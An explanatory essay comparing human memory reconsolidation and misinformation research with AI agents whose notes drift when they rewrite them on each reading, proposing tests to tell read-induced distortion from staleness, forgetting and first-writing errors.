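# Does rereading distort the record? Human memory reconsolidation and AI agents that rewrite their notes

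## What it means for a record to be changed by being read

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and acts over many steps or sessions. Many agents keep written notes between sessions, and some edit a note every time they consult it. Human memory may work in a similar way. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long debated whether recalling an event opens the memory of it to change, and so to distortion. If both claims hold, people and agents do the most damage to the records they use most.

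In an invented example, a small manufacturer has an agent that orders its parts and keeps a note on one supplier, a foundry. On the first day the agent writes, based on the emails in its log: "Two of nine deliveries late, both in January, when floods closed the road. Dana can usually get 5% off orders above 500 units." Every morning it opens the note, uses it to plan the day's orders and saves a tidied version. After a week the note has become "Some late deliveries in winter. Dana gives 5% off large orders." After a month it is "Often late. 5% discount available."

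Nothing new has happened at the foundry, no new email has come in, and nobody has tampered with the file. Each edit looks reasonable on its own, since it makes the text a bit shorter and cleaner and keeps nearly the same meaning. Yet the agent now sends urgent orders elsewhere because of a flood, and it budgets for a discount that depended on the size of the order and on Dana. The emails are the original, unedited record of what happened, so it matters a good deal whether they still exist.

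### Notes outside the context window

A language model works only on the text in its context window, which has limited space and holds its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and each turn of the loop adds text. According to the guide, a model also recalls details less accurately as the window fills, so it helps to keep the window short even before it runs out of space. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and starts a fresh window from the summary. Another is to write notes to a file outside the window and load them again later.

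Agents still need notes when their context windows get bigger. Text in the window lasts only as long as the active prompt, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out. Another survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), says that a longer window gives the model more room to work, but does not provide storage that persists between sessions or a way to pick one item out of months of history. The same survey credits earlier reviewers with dividing an agent's memory work into writing, managing and reading. Tidying the supplier note is managing, although it happens during reading.

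Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one such arrangement. The agent has a directory of files and six commands, which let it view, create, rename and delete files, insert lines, and replace one string with another. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the agent to look at its directory before doing anything else, record progress as it works, and assume that its context could vanish at any moment. For agents that leave clutter behind, Anthropic suggests a reminder to keep the files "up-to-date, coherent and organized". For software projects that run over several sessions, it recommends reading the notes at the start of each session and updating the progress log at the end. The supplier agent's routine is an excessive version of this.

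Viewing a file in this system does not change it. To edit the file, the agent must issue a separate command, which it may or may not do. Saying that an agent's note "changes by being read" is therefore shorthand for a design or habit, here called rewrite on read, in which consulting a note leads the agent to edit or re-summarise it. The supplier agent's edit is also an in-place rewrite, meaning that new words replace the old ones, which are lost unless the developer's storage keeps earlier versions. In an append-only store, the agent could add a second entry but could not change the first.

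### Encoding, storage and retrieval

Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, an introductory psychology text, divides memory into encoding (the initial learning of information), storage (maintaining it over time), and retrieval (accessing it when needed). Someone who meets a woman at a party has to associate her name with her face, remember the pairing for a week, and then recall her name when they meet again. The person may fail to recall the name (forgetting) or call her by someone else's (misremembering).

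Writing, storing and reading a file roughly correspond to encoding, storage and retrieval in human memory, but the two kinds of storage differ. A file on a disk does not change on its own. A memory trace, the physical change that an experience leaves in the brain, is stabilised after learning through a process called consolidation. (Papers on agents often use the same word for merging records into summaries or lessons.) Researchers also cannot read a memory trace directly, so they cannot compare it with an earlier version letter by letter, as they could with a file. Noba distinguishes information that is available, meaning stored somewhere, from information that is accessible, meaning that the person can retrieve it. Researchers observe only the accessible part.

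Retrieval, too, is less like reading than the scheme suggests. According to Noba, a person remembers by combining surviving traces with present beliefs about what must have happened, and "every time we retrieve a memory, it is altered". This differs from taking a book from a shelf and putting it back unchanged, which is how people tend to picture retrieval. In Noba's example, a dog gets to a child's birthday cake first, and the child tells the story for years. At some point the child gets wrong where the dog found the cake, repeats the mistake in later tellings, and ends up remembering the wrong place as fact.

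A memory can be altered without being distorted. For example, retrieving a memory can make it easier to retrieve again, which is a change for the better. The comparison with AI agents concerns the narrower claim that recall makes the content of a memory less true to the event.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that an agent that rewrites its notes when it reads them distorts them over repeated readings, as people supposedly distort memories by recalling them. Each rewrite can lose a little information, and the next one starts from the altered version.

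Rereading alone could not distort a record, even where reading physically disturbs it. In the magnetic-core memory of computers from roughly 1955 to 1975, the circuit read a bit by forcing it to zero and detecting whether this produced a pulse. Reading therefore erased the value, and the circuit had to write it back at once. Because it wrote back exactly the same value, the record survived any number of reads. An AI agent that saves a tidied paragraph writes back a paraphrase, which can change what the record says.

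*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates where that could lead. A user mentions liking mild spicy food. The note becomes "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. This example is an illustration, not an observed case. The paper also attributes the drift to repeated summarising in general, which can happen on a timer or whenever new messages arrive, even if nobody consults the note.

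*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws an explicit analogy with reconsolidation in human memory. This is the proposed process by which a memory reactivated by a reminder or an act of recall becomes labile, or open to being weakened or changed, and must be stabilised again. According to the paper, existing agent systems mainly update memory when new information arrives and treat retrieval as the final step. The paper considers this a shortcoming and argues that agent memory should evolve through use, though its own system adjusts the links between memories and leaves their content alone. Change through use may therefore be a feature, but the resemblance to human memory is not enough to establish whether it also causes damage.

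### Four tests

The hypothesis makes four commitments, and each can fail separately.

1. *Unread notes stay unchanged.* Have the agent write notes on two foundries on the same day, consult one every morning and leave the other shut. After a month, compare both files with their first versions. If reading triggers the change, the shut file is still identical to the letter. If a nightly clean-up job has rewritten both, the schedule did it.

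2. *Damage grows with the number of reads, not with age.* Two notes of the same age, one read thirty times and the other three, should differ in how far they have strayed. Ordinary use muddles this, since a note that an agent consults often tends to be an old note about a busy supplier, on whom new information keeps arriving. Research on people faces the same tangle. *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* offers a model for the design: it treats repeated retrieval and the passage of time as separate influences on people's memories of their own lives. The growth need not follow a straight line. A note that has shrunk to five words has little left to lose.

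3. *Later versions resemble the last version more than the original.* In people this is retrieval-induced distortion, the shift of later recall towards what a person recalled last time and away from the event. The birthday cake is an everyday example.

4. *The original cannot be recovered.* The old content has to be gone, and not merely harder to reach.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues built a benchmark that helps to show what the first two tests demand. In Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, the agent reads its memory at each checkpoint without changing it, answers questions, and then takes in the next session's dialogue. The rule for the next state of the memory is

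$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t)$$

where $M_t$ is the present memory, $H_t$ is the latest session's dialogue and $U$ is the memory system's procedure for writing. The number of reads appears nowhere in it. Such a memory could lose fact after fact over two hundred sessions and still fail the first test, because an extra read would make no difference.

Resemblance to the last version is weak evidence that a record was rewritten from it, unless someone designs the comparison with care. In any chain of small edits, the thirtieth version will be closer to the twenty-ninth than to the first, whatever causes the edits. A planted error is better evidence. Suppose someone changes "Dana" to "Diana" in Thursday's note while the emails still have the right name. The error will disappear from Friday's note if the agent works from the log, but if it works from its own last version, "Diana" will stay and may well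 still be there in a month. The equivalent test for people is whether a mistake from one telling turns up again in the next or each telling has new mistakes.

Recovery is the hardest of the four tests to judge in people. Failure to recall the original never proves that it is gone, since another cue might still bring it back. *The computational nature of memory modification* begins by leaving open whether retrieval makes the contents of a memory trace modifiable, affects how accessible the trace is later, or both. *Enlightenment beats prejudice* compares two images of memory. The familiar one, and the only one that satisfies the fourth test, is metal hammered into a new shape on an anvil. The other is "memory metal", an alloy that can be hammered out of shape but springs back under the right conditions.

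Whether an agent's lost details can be recovered depends on what else the developer has kept. No prompt can recover the January flood from the note "Often late". If the emails survive, the agent or its owner can restore the note in a minute, so the damage is real but not permanent. It therefore makes sense to assess recovery twice, once from the note alone and once from everything the system stores.

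### Other ways for a note to go wrong

A note can be wrong or useless without having been distorted by use. The phenomenon closest to such distortion is forgetting. Psychologists often start from Daniel Schacter's list of memory's "sins", which *Time in mind* sorts into omissions, such as fading with time, and commissions, such as attributing a detail to the wrong source. In the supplier note, the loss of Dana's name is an omission and "often late" is a commission. The two are harder to separate in text, because an omission can produce a falsehood. If the flood is left out, a true sentence about two late deliveries becomes misleading. Anyone scoring such notes should count missing facts and false ones separately, then examine how the false ones arose.

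An agent can also forget something when its note is intact. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the loss of details in writing and rewriting from interference, where similar entries accumulate and make it harder for the agent to retrieve the one it needs. With forty foundries on file, the agent may retrieve the wrong one. In psychologists' terms, the right note is available but not accessible.

A stale note is one that has stayed the same while the world changed. If the council raises the road above the flood line, the first day's note becomes a poor guide to next January, even though its text is unchanged. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around stored beliefs that later evidence has made invalid, including cases where a change in one fact ought to undermine another. *PACMI* (2026) stresses that a stale note can still be a true record of the past. Staleness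 and distortion call for opposite treatment, since a stale note needs an update and a distorted one has already had too many. An evaluation that checks only whether the agent's answer is correct today will not distinguish between them.

Some notes are wrong when they are first written, and rereading may entrench these mistakes but does not cause them. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mistakes in extracting a memory from a conversation from mistakes in updating it or using it to answer questions. In one of its examples, a user says a recent fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an earlier dislike, and the memory system stores "Dislikes parrots". People also make errors when first forming a memory. Noba cites the sentence "The karate champion hit the cinder block", which people tend to remember as saying that the champion broke the block. The first version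 of a note can also leave things out, because the writer has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the questions will be. *MemoryTax* (2026) points out that a stronger model consulting the store later cannot recover what the writer omitted.

To tell these apart in practice, an investigator needs the original record and a dated copy of every version of the note. Differences between the emails and the first version are first-writing errors. Changes between the first version and the latest that no new information justifies may be distortion through use. To support that explanation, the number of reads must account for the changes better than elapsed time does. Even this test can mislead if the operator switched to another model halfway through the month, since a new model may rewrite an old note in its own way. Zhu and colleagues class that as maintenance damage and measure it against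 a paired run without the switch.

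## Experiments that interfere with a memory after a reminder

For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists believed that a memory was fragile only while it was new. Their evidence came from treatments such as electroconvulsive shock, a current strong enough to cause a seizure. A shock just after learning makes an animal forget what it learned, but the same shock a few hours later leaves the memory intact. As Nader recounts in *Memory traces unbound* (2003), researchers concluded that consolidation ends this fragile period permanently, which would mean that recalling an old memory does not alter it.

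The experiments that challenged this view follow the same basic design. An animal or a person learns something, and the researchers wait until the memory is stable. They then bring it back with a reminder and interfere with it, using a drug or a new task. If the interference damages the memory only after a reminder, the reminder must have made the memory vulnerable. The group that gets the interference without the reminder corresponds to the note that stays shut in the first of the four tests.

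### A tone, a reminder and a drug

In 1968 Misanin, Miller and Lewis trained rats to fear a signal, waited a day and gave them an electroconvulsive shock. Without a reminder of the training, the shock did not affect the memory, as the theory predicted. But when the researchers reminded the rats of the training just before the shock, the rats behaved the next day as if they had forgotten it. Both groups had equally old memories and received the same shock, so the reminder had to explain the difference. According to Nader, this comparison set the field's criterion that a treatment acts on reconsolidation only if it works after a reminder and fails without one. Some laboratories repeated the result and others could not, and neuroscientists then mostly neglected it.

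An electroconvulsive shock affects the whole brain, which makes its effects hard to interpret. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, instead used a drug aimed at one part of the brain. They first paired a tone with a shock to rats' feet. Frightened rats freeze, so the time they spend frozen when they hear the tone measures their memory. Later, the rats heard the tone without a shock as a reminder, and they froze. Shortly afterwards, the researchers infused anisomycin, which stops cells from making proteins, into the lateral and basal nuclei of the amygdala, a probable storage site for learned fear. When the rats next heard the tone, they froze less. This happened whether the reminder came one day or fourteen days after the training.

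The comparison groups rule out simpler explanations. Rats that heard the tone and then received the carrier fluid without the drug stayed afraid, so neither the needle nor the tone alone had weakened the memory. Rats that received anisomycin without hearing the tone also stayed afraid, which means the drug does not simply erase stored fear or leave rats unable to freeze. The drug had no effect when the researchers infused it six hours after the reminder, so the vulnerable period must have ended by then.

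Kindt (2018), in *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory*, also notes that the rats were still afraid four hours after the reminder and the drug, and that their fear had faded only by the next day. This delay suggests that the drug stopped the brain from stabilising the memory again, rather than erasing it immediately. Reconsolidation theory predicts this result if restabilising a memory requires new proteins.

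Debiec and colleagues then found a similar effect in much older memories, in an experiment that Nader describes. Rats that have received shocks in a particular box still fear it if their hippocampus, which the brain needs for many new memories, is destroyed 45 days later. But when the researchers put the rats back in the box for 90 seconds before the surgery, the rats lost their fear, and it did not return in later tests. After this reminder, the memory depended on the hippocampus again for about two days.

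### Why many reminders do nothing

Researchers soon found that some reminders leave a memory as stable as before. The memory's age appears to matter. *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) reviews animal studies in which drugs given after a reminder weakened memories that were a day or a week old, but had less effect on memories older than two weeks to a month. It also cites a human experiment in which new learning after a reminder impaired memories formed one or seven days earlier, but not those formed 28 days earlier. Strong memories, such as those from long training, are also harder to disrupt. However, a longer reminder, or one that includes something new, can make an old or strong memory vulnerable.

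The length of the reminder also matters because each time a rat hears the tone without a shock, it can learn that the tone has become safe, which psychologists call extinction. Nader describes two studies, one on learned dislike of a taste and one on avoidance of a dangerous place, in which animals given anisomycin after the reminder kept responding as if the danger remained, the opposite of the drug's usual effect. In both studies the reminder had been long enough to cause extinction, so the drug had apparently blocked the new learning without affecting the old memory. The same drug can therefore weaken a fear after a short reminder and preserve it after a long one.

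Many researchers now think that a reminder also has to contain a prediction error, a mismatch between what it leads the animal to expect and what happens. If reconsolidation serves to keep memories up to date, there is little need to reopen one when everything goes as expected. For an animal that has always received a shock with the tone, the tone alone is surprising, but the tone followed by the usual shock is not. Kindt argues that surprise is necessary but not sufficient, because a series of surprises starts extinction. She describes a "limbo state" between reconsolidation and extinction, in which the drug no longer affects the memory and extinction has not yet begun.

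These limits are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute. When a drug does nothing after a reminder, the theory's defenders can reply that the memory was too old or too strong, or that the reminder was too familiar or too surprising. Kindt acknowledges part of the difficulty. Evidence for a limit usually comes from failures with a single type of reminder, and some researchers doubt that any true limits exist. In animals, the only sign that a reminder contained enough surprise was that the memory changed afterwards, which makes an explanation based on surprise circular.

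### Lost or out of reach

A rat that no longer freezes at the tone may have lost the memory, or it may still have the memory but be unable to retrieve it from the tone. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2019), in *Memory Integration as a Challenge to the Consolidation/Reconsolidation Hypothesis*, argue for the second explanation. They start from state-dependent memory, in which animals that learn something under alcohol, morphine or another drug often perform worse when sober because one of the memory's cues is missing. Drugs that cause amnesia also make an animal feel very different, and they propose that this feeling becomes part of any memory that is active when the drug is given. In their view, the rat doesn't freeze the next day because the feeling has gone and the tone alone is too weak a cue.

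This account also explains why the rats were still afraid after four hours. They were still in the state the drug had caused, so the cue was still present. The two theories predict different results from a second dose given before the test. If the drug has prevented storage, the second dose cannot help, but if the drug's effects have become a cue, it should bring the memory back.

Discover's *Time to Rethink the Reconsolidation Theory of Memory?* reports that in 2015 Gisquet-Verrier, Riccio and colleagues gave rats cycloheximide, which blocks protein synthesis much as anisomycin does, after a reminder. The rats later remembered less, as reconsolidation theory predicts, but a second dose before the test fully restored their performance. Lithium chloride, which causes nausea and does not block protein synthesis, had the same two effects. The groups were fairly small, but an older experiment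 had a similar result. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* describes how researchers cooled animals until they forgot their training, then reversed the amnesia by cooling them again before the test.

The drug-state account has its own gaps, which Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio acknowledge. Several laboratories gave a second dose and saw no recovery. State dependence also cannot explain why some drugs improve a memory when an animal receives them after training, so they attribute that effect to arousal. They agree with reconsolidation theorists that a reminder makes a memory malleable for a while, but in their theory the new information joins the old without replacing it. In an agent's notes, the equivalent would be adding an entry that makes the first one hard to find, rather than rewriting the first one in place.

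The evidence on permanence is therefore mixed. Debiec's rats showed no recovery, the cycloheximide rats recovered completely, and in a study that Nader reviews, chicks that forgot after a reminder and a drug later remembered. The original effect, though famous, also does not always replicate. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021) injected rats after a reminder and found no amnesia, although they used enough animals to detect it. *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* reports twelve experiments, mostly with propranolol, a common heart drug. A minority of them slightly reduced freezing, and the rest did not reduce it.

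One possible reason is that a drug injected into the body takes time to reach the brain. Nader suggested in 2003 that reconsolidation might already be over by the time such a drug took effect. He and his colleagues had infused their drug directly into the amygdala. Positive results still continue to appear. *Ayahuasca Impairs Fear Memory Reconsolidation and Promotes Rapid Structural Plasticity* reports less freezing in animals that received the psychedelic brew either 20 minutes before a reminder or three hours after it. Researchers have now found reminder-dependent forgetting in rodents, chicks, crabs and slugs, which is good support for the basic effect. They cannot yet predict which procedure will produce it, or tell whether the memory is permanently lost.

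### Finger-tapping sequences

Anisomycin is too toxic for human volunteers, so researchers have mostly used propranolol or, more often for memories of facts and events, a second task that competes with the first. Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) point out in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation* that it is unclear how learning something new would interrupt a molecular process that an infusion into the amygdala can block. Their paper is the most thorough attempt to repeat the experiment that convinced many people that human memories reconsolidate.

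In *Dissociable stages of human memory consolidation and reconsolidation*, Walker, Brakefield, Hobson and colleagues (2003) had people repeatedly tap a five-digit sequence, such as 4-1-3-2-4, on a keyboard as fast and accurately as they could. A day later, sixteen of them practised it briefly and then learned a different sequence. On the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence had fallen by about 57% since the brief practice, though their speed had barely changed. People who did only one of these things on the second day, either practising the old sequence or learning the new one, got better at the old sequence overnight.

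Hardwicke and colleagues repeated the reminder condition four times, with sixteen people each time. They checked unclear details with the senior member of the original team. They wrote their own software for one experiment, used the original team's software for another, and made the task harder in the remaining two. Average accuracy fell by less than 1%, and speed rose by about 4%. They then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The pooled accuracy data were 5.7 times as probable if there was no impairment as if there was one, and the speed data were 36 times as probable. When they added an estimate for the original experiment, which had found a large effect, the figure for accuracy dropped to 2.1, which is weak evidence either way.

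They also tried three versions with longer sequences, similar to phone numbers or passwords, which people had to recall. All 48 participants learned a sequence of ten items perfectly. The next day, 32 of them recalled it before learning a new one, while the other 16 learned the new one without recalling the old one first. On the third day, the researchers scored how closely each attempt matched the old sequence, with 1 for a perfect match. The reminded groups averaged 0.64 and the group without a reminder averaged 0.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what reconsolidation theory predicts.

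The reminded participants' advantage does not prove that recall protects a memory. After their single attempt at recall, they saw the correct sequence twice more, and the extra study could account for the advantage. The comparison does show that people forget a good deal when they learn competing material, whether or not a reminder comes first. A researcher who tested only reminded participants would have seen their scores fall from 0.75 to 0.64 and might have attributed the drop to reconsolidation.

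Supporters can object that practising a familiar sequence involves no prediction error. Hardwicke and colleagues reply that Walker's participants also practised the whole sequence, so this objection would leave the original result unexplained. They also cite experiments in animals and people in which an unsurprising reminder appeared to make a memory vulnerable, and others in which a surprising reminder did not. Related tapping studies provide little support for the original result. In most of their conditions, performance did not fall as expected, and where very short reminders did reduce it, people recovered within the same test session.

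### Objects from a blue basket

Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsolidation of episodic memories*, asked whether reminders also affect memory for events. On a Monday, an experimenter took twenty objects, including a balloon, a sponge and a whistle, out of a bag one at a time and put them in a blue basket. Students named each object and then tried to recall the set. They repeated this until they recalled at least seventeen objects or had tried four times. On Wednesday, the same experimenter showed some of the students the empty basket and asked, "Do you remember this basket and what we did with it?" They could describe the procedure, but she stopped them if they began to name objects. These students then learned a second set of twenty objects, including an apple and a battery, all laid out together on a table. Other students learned the second set in a different room with a different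 experimenter and got no reminder.

On Friday everyone tried to recall Monday's objects. The reminder made no difference to how many they got right, but the reminded students also listed many of Wednesday's objects as Monday's, which the others rarely did. When Hupbach and colleagues tested another group on Wednesday, right after the second set, the students made few such errors with or without a reminder. In a third experiment, the reminder did not affect memory for Wednesday's set, so the mixing went in one direction.

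Hupbach and colleagues concluded that the reminder had reopened Monday's memory and that Wednesday's objects had become part of it, through a process that takes time. The groups had only twelve students each, but the pattern has appeared again, for instance in the control group of *When Forgetting Preserves Memory*. The damage differed from that in rats. The students remembered as much of Monday's list as anyone else but added false items to it, which in the supplier's note would be a commission rather than an omission.

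Sederberg, Gershman, Polyn and Norman argued in 2011 that the same result can arise without any change to the original memory. They used the temporal context model, a mathematical theory in which people attach each thing they learn to a mental context, a blend of their recent thoughts and surroundings. The context shifts gradually with each new item:

$$c_i = \rho\,c_{i-1} + \beta\,c^{\mathrm{in}}_i$$

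Here $c_{i-1}$ is the context before item $i$, and $c^{\mathrm{in}}_i$ is whatever the item brings to mind. The weights $\rho$ and $\beta$ set how much of the old context stays and how much of the new enters. To remember a list, a person brings its context back to mind and recalls the items attached to similar contexts.

In the model's account of the basket experiment, the reminder on Wednesday brings back Monday's context, and the student learns the new objects while that context is still in the blend. The new objects, including the apple and the battery, become attached to Monday's context as well as Wednesday's. When the experimenter asks on Friday for Monday's objects, Monday's context calls up both sets, even though the memory of Monday's objects has not changed. Monday's objects have no matching link to Wednesday's context because the student learned them before that context existed,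 which helps to explain why the mixing goes one way.

Gershman, Schapiro, Hupbach and Norman looked for this process with a brain scanner in 2013. They showed people pictures of scenes between the objects of the first list, but not the second. If brain activity typical of viewing scenes appeared while a person studied the second list, the first list's context had presumably come back to mind. Such activity predicted that people would later assign objects from the second list to the first. This supports the context account, and Hupbach, whose earlier interpretation it challenges, was one of the researchers. The lack of intrusions on the same day is harder to explain this way, because the wrong links should exist as soon as a person has learned the second list. Perhaps people can easily tell two lists apart when they saw one of them a few minutes ago.

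### Pictures and personal memories

Other researchers looked for a loss of the original memory instead of a mixture. Wichert, Wolf and Schwabe had reported that people recognised fewer pictures from a week earlier if they had recalled them and then learned new ones. Neither recalling the old pictures nor learning new ones had this effect on its own. Van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, repeated the experiment with 96 students and a larger set of pictures, because a set of sixteen might have been too easy. The students saw 60 pictures on the first day and had to pick them out from among 120 others on the ninth. Their score was the percentage of the 60 they recognised minus the percentage of the others they wrongly accepted.

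| What the students did on day 8 | Average score on day 9 |
|---|---|
| Recalled the old pictures, then learned new ones | 64% |
| Learned new pictures only | 66% |
| Recalled the old pictures only | 73% |
| Neither | 76% |

The students who had recalled the old pictures and then learned new ones did worse than those who had only recalled the old ones. This is weak evidence for reconsolidation theory, because learning new pictures lowered scores almost as much in students who had no reminder. The data were only about twice as probable if the reminder had added to the harm as if it had not, which van Schie and colleagues regard as too little to support a conclusion. Students falsely accepted the new pictures, if anything, slightly less often after a reminder (12%) than without one (13%), so the mixing that Hupbach had found did not appear either.

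A later experiment by Wichert and colleagues suggests one reason for the discrepancy. According to *Controlling unwanted memories*, intrusions into the old memory depended on how well people had learned the new pictures, and studying them three times had more effect than studying them once. Stronger interference might therefore have produced the missing effect, though this explanation came after the fact. *Behavioral reconsolidation interference with episodic memory within-subjects is elusive* (Levy, Mika and colleagues, 2018) also found no added harm from a reminder in any of three experiments.

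There are also positive findings for personal memories. In *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) asked people to recall experiences from their own past and then memorise a story. A week later they remembered less about the neutral experiences but no less about the emotional ones. The story had no effect on people who had not recalled the experiences first. Kim and colleagues review experiments on museum visits in which recall made some memories more accurate and others less so. Personal memories are closer to everyday remembering than sequences of digits are, but they are harder to check because researchers seldom have a full record of someone's past.

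Scully, Napper and Hupbach (2017) concluded from a meta-analysis of human studies of memory for events that interference after a reminder changes what people later recall. New learning after a reminder reliably increased intrusions, in which people recall new material as part of the old. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio cite the meta-analysis for their view that the effect in Hupbach's method consists mainly of intrusions rather than forgetting. The pooled result doesn't settle the matter, because positive findings are easier to publish, which biases the studies it draws on. It also can't show whether the reminder reopened the old memory or people assigned the new material to the wrong context, since both explanations predict many of the same intrusions. For now, the human evidence for mixing old and new material is stronger than the evidence for losing the original, and even the mixing may have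 nothing to do with reconsolidation.

### Fear and propranolol

Experiments on human fear are closer to the rat studies. On the first day, people see a picture followed by an unpleasant electric shock. The next day they see the picture again without the shock, as a reminder, and take 40 milligrams of propranolol at around the same time. On the third day, researchers play a sudden loud noise during the picture and measure how hard the person blinks, since frightened people startle more. In Kindt's laboratory, the drug repeatedly removed the extra startle, and the methods that usually revive a fear did not bring it back.

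The same people still expected a shock when they saw the picture. Even if propranolol did remove their startle reaction, they still knew what had happened, and the drug did not make anyone's account of the experiment less accurate. This limits the comparison with written notes, which consist entirely of that kind of knowledge.

The effect does not always appear. Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt (2017), in *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, tested whether a new setting would stop a reminder from working. Forty people learned to fear two pictures, a spider and a gun, and then saw one of them again before taking propranolol. Some saw it against the same background as before, and others against a new one. The drug should have reduced fear of that picture when the background was familiar, but it failed with both backgrounds, so the experiment could not show whether a new setting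 limits the effect.

An earlier experiment by Sevenster and colleagues had seemed to identify exactly how much surprise a reminder needs. Participants received a shock after every second appearance of a picture. The next day, they saw the picture one, two or four times without a shock. One appearance fitted the pattern, so it contained no prediction error. Two contained a single error, because the second should have brought a shock, and four contained several. Propranolol reduced fear only in the people who saw the picture twice.

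Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, tried to repeat this in a preregistered study of 91 people in the same laboratory. They replaced the spider and the gun with coloured patterns, because people in a pilot had not learned which of the original pictures was safe, and they now told participants that the shock would come on every other trial. Propranolol had no detectable effect on the group that saw two patterns without a shock. But the groups that should have stayed afraid did not respond differently to the dangerous and safe patterns. Without clear fear in the control groups, the experiment could not show whether the drug had removed any, so it is more a failure to confirm the theory than evidence against it.

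Researchers still have not agreed on how much surprise is right. *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a recent review, reports that when extinction training follows the reminder, several prediction errors weaken a fear more effectively than one. Sevenster and colleagues had found that several errors protected the memory from propranolol. Both findings could be true because the treatments differ, but they leave no general rule about which reminders open a memory to change.

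In a well-known experiment by Schiller and colleagues, people saw a feared picture once as a reminder, ten minutes before extinction training, in which the picture was shown repeatedly with nothing bad happening. They were less likely to become afraid again later than people who had no reminder. The recent paper *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* finds that only a minority of later studies have repeated this result. In one of the later studies, with 244 participants, fear returned whether or not people had received the reminder.

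Results in patients remain mixed. *Mapping memory at scale* describes encouraging results with propranolol in healthy volunteers but inconsistent ones in trials on post-traumatic stress disorder. In *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025) showed a tarantula to 69 people with a spider phobia and gave them propranolol or a placebo. They found that lasting relief depended on encountering a spider again within days. This suggests that people need later experience to make the change last, which would be odd if the treatment simply deleted the fear while the memory was open to change.

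*Post-retrieval noradrenergic activation impairs subsequent memory depending on cortico-hippocampal reactivation*, a recent brain-imaging study, offers a more specific explanation for some of the variation. It reports that people remembered something less well later if the activity of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal, was raised after they recalled it. Raising the stress hormone cortisol did not have this effect. The harm depended on how strongly the original pattern of brain activity had returned during recall. If other laboratories confirm this, researchers could check whether a reminder had brought a memory back before they interfered with it, instead of inferring this from the outcome.

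### When nothing follows the reminder

In most of these experiments, the damage comes from a step that follows the reminder. Control groups that were reminded without that later step therefore test more directly whether remembering harms a memory. The rats that heard the tone and received a drug-free infusion stayed afraid. Walker's participants who practised the old sequence and learned nothing else became faster and more accurate. In van Schie's experiment, students who recalled the old pictures and saw no new ones scored 73%, compared with 76% for those who did neither, a small gap given how widely scores varied within each group.

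Reminders can even strengthen a memory. *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans* presents strengthening as one function of reconsolidation, and cites a study in which repeatedly returning rats to the training place strengthened a recent memory. Hardwicke and colleagues point to a large body of research in which retrieving something makes it easier to recall later. On this evidence, more reads do not in themselves mean more damage, contrary to what the second of the four tests would require.

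Not every reminder makes a memory labile. According to Kindt, small differences in the procedure can determine whether the person simply retrieves the memory, reopens it, enters the limbo state or begins to learn something new. Only reopening leaves the old memory open to interference. An agent that saves a tidied note after every reading has no comparable filter, because it edits the note whether or not it has encountered anything unexpected.

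The reassurance is limited, however, because people who retell an event have to put the memory into words and may introduce mistakes that no experimenter supplied. A rat that hears a tone, or a student who looks at an empty basket, does not have to describe anything.

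## Experiments that mislead witnesses after the event

In most human experiments on reminders, people learned something new, such as a second tapping sequence, that was not presented as an account of the original event. Witnesses to a crash or a robbery, however, hear other accounts of what they saw from police officers, journalists and each other, and some of these accounts are wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such accounts affect memory, but for most of that time they did not refer to reconsolidation.

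The wording of a question can change what people report. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students whose question used the words "smashed into" estimated about 40 miles an hour on average, and those whose question used "hit" estimated 34. In a second experiment, the researchers asked a week later whether students had seen broken glass, although the film had shown none. Sixteen of the 50 students who had read "smashed" said they had, compared with seven of the 50 who had read "hit".

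### The stop sign and the yield sign

In the standard experiment, people witness an event, receive misleading information about it and then take a memory test. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) ran the best-known version in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. In their first experiment, 195 students watched 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun drives up to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign. The question named either a stop sign or a yield sign, and for about half the students it named the wrong one. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, they looked at pairs of slides and picked the one in each pair that they had seen before.

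Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one. Psychologists call such a loss of accuracy the misinformation effect. The 34-point gap exaggerates the effect because the question had helped the first group. Loftus and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their last experiment, which used a different accident and four different objects. For instance, people who had seen skis leaning against a tree might read that a shovel was there. Participants chose correctly 55% of the time after a misleading description and 71% of the time after one that did not mention the object.

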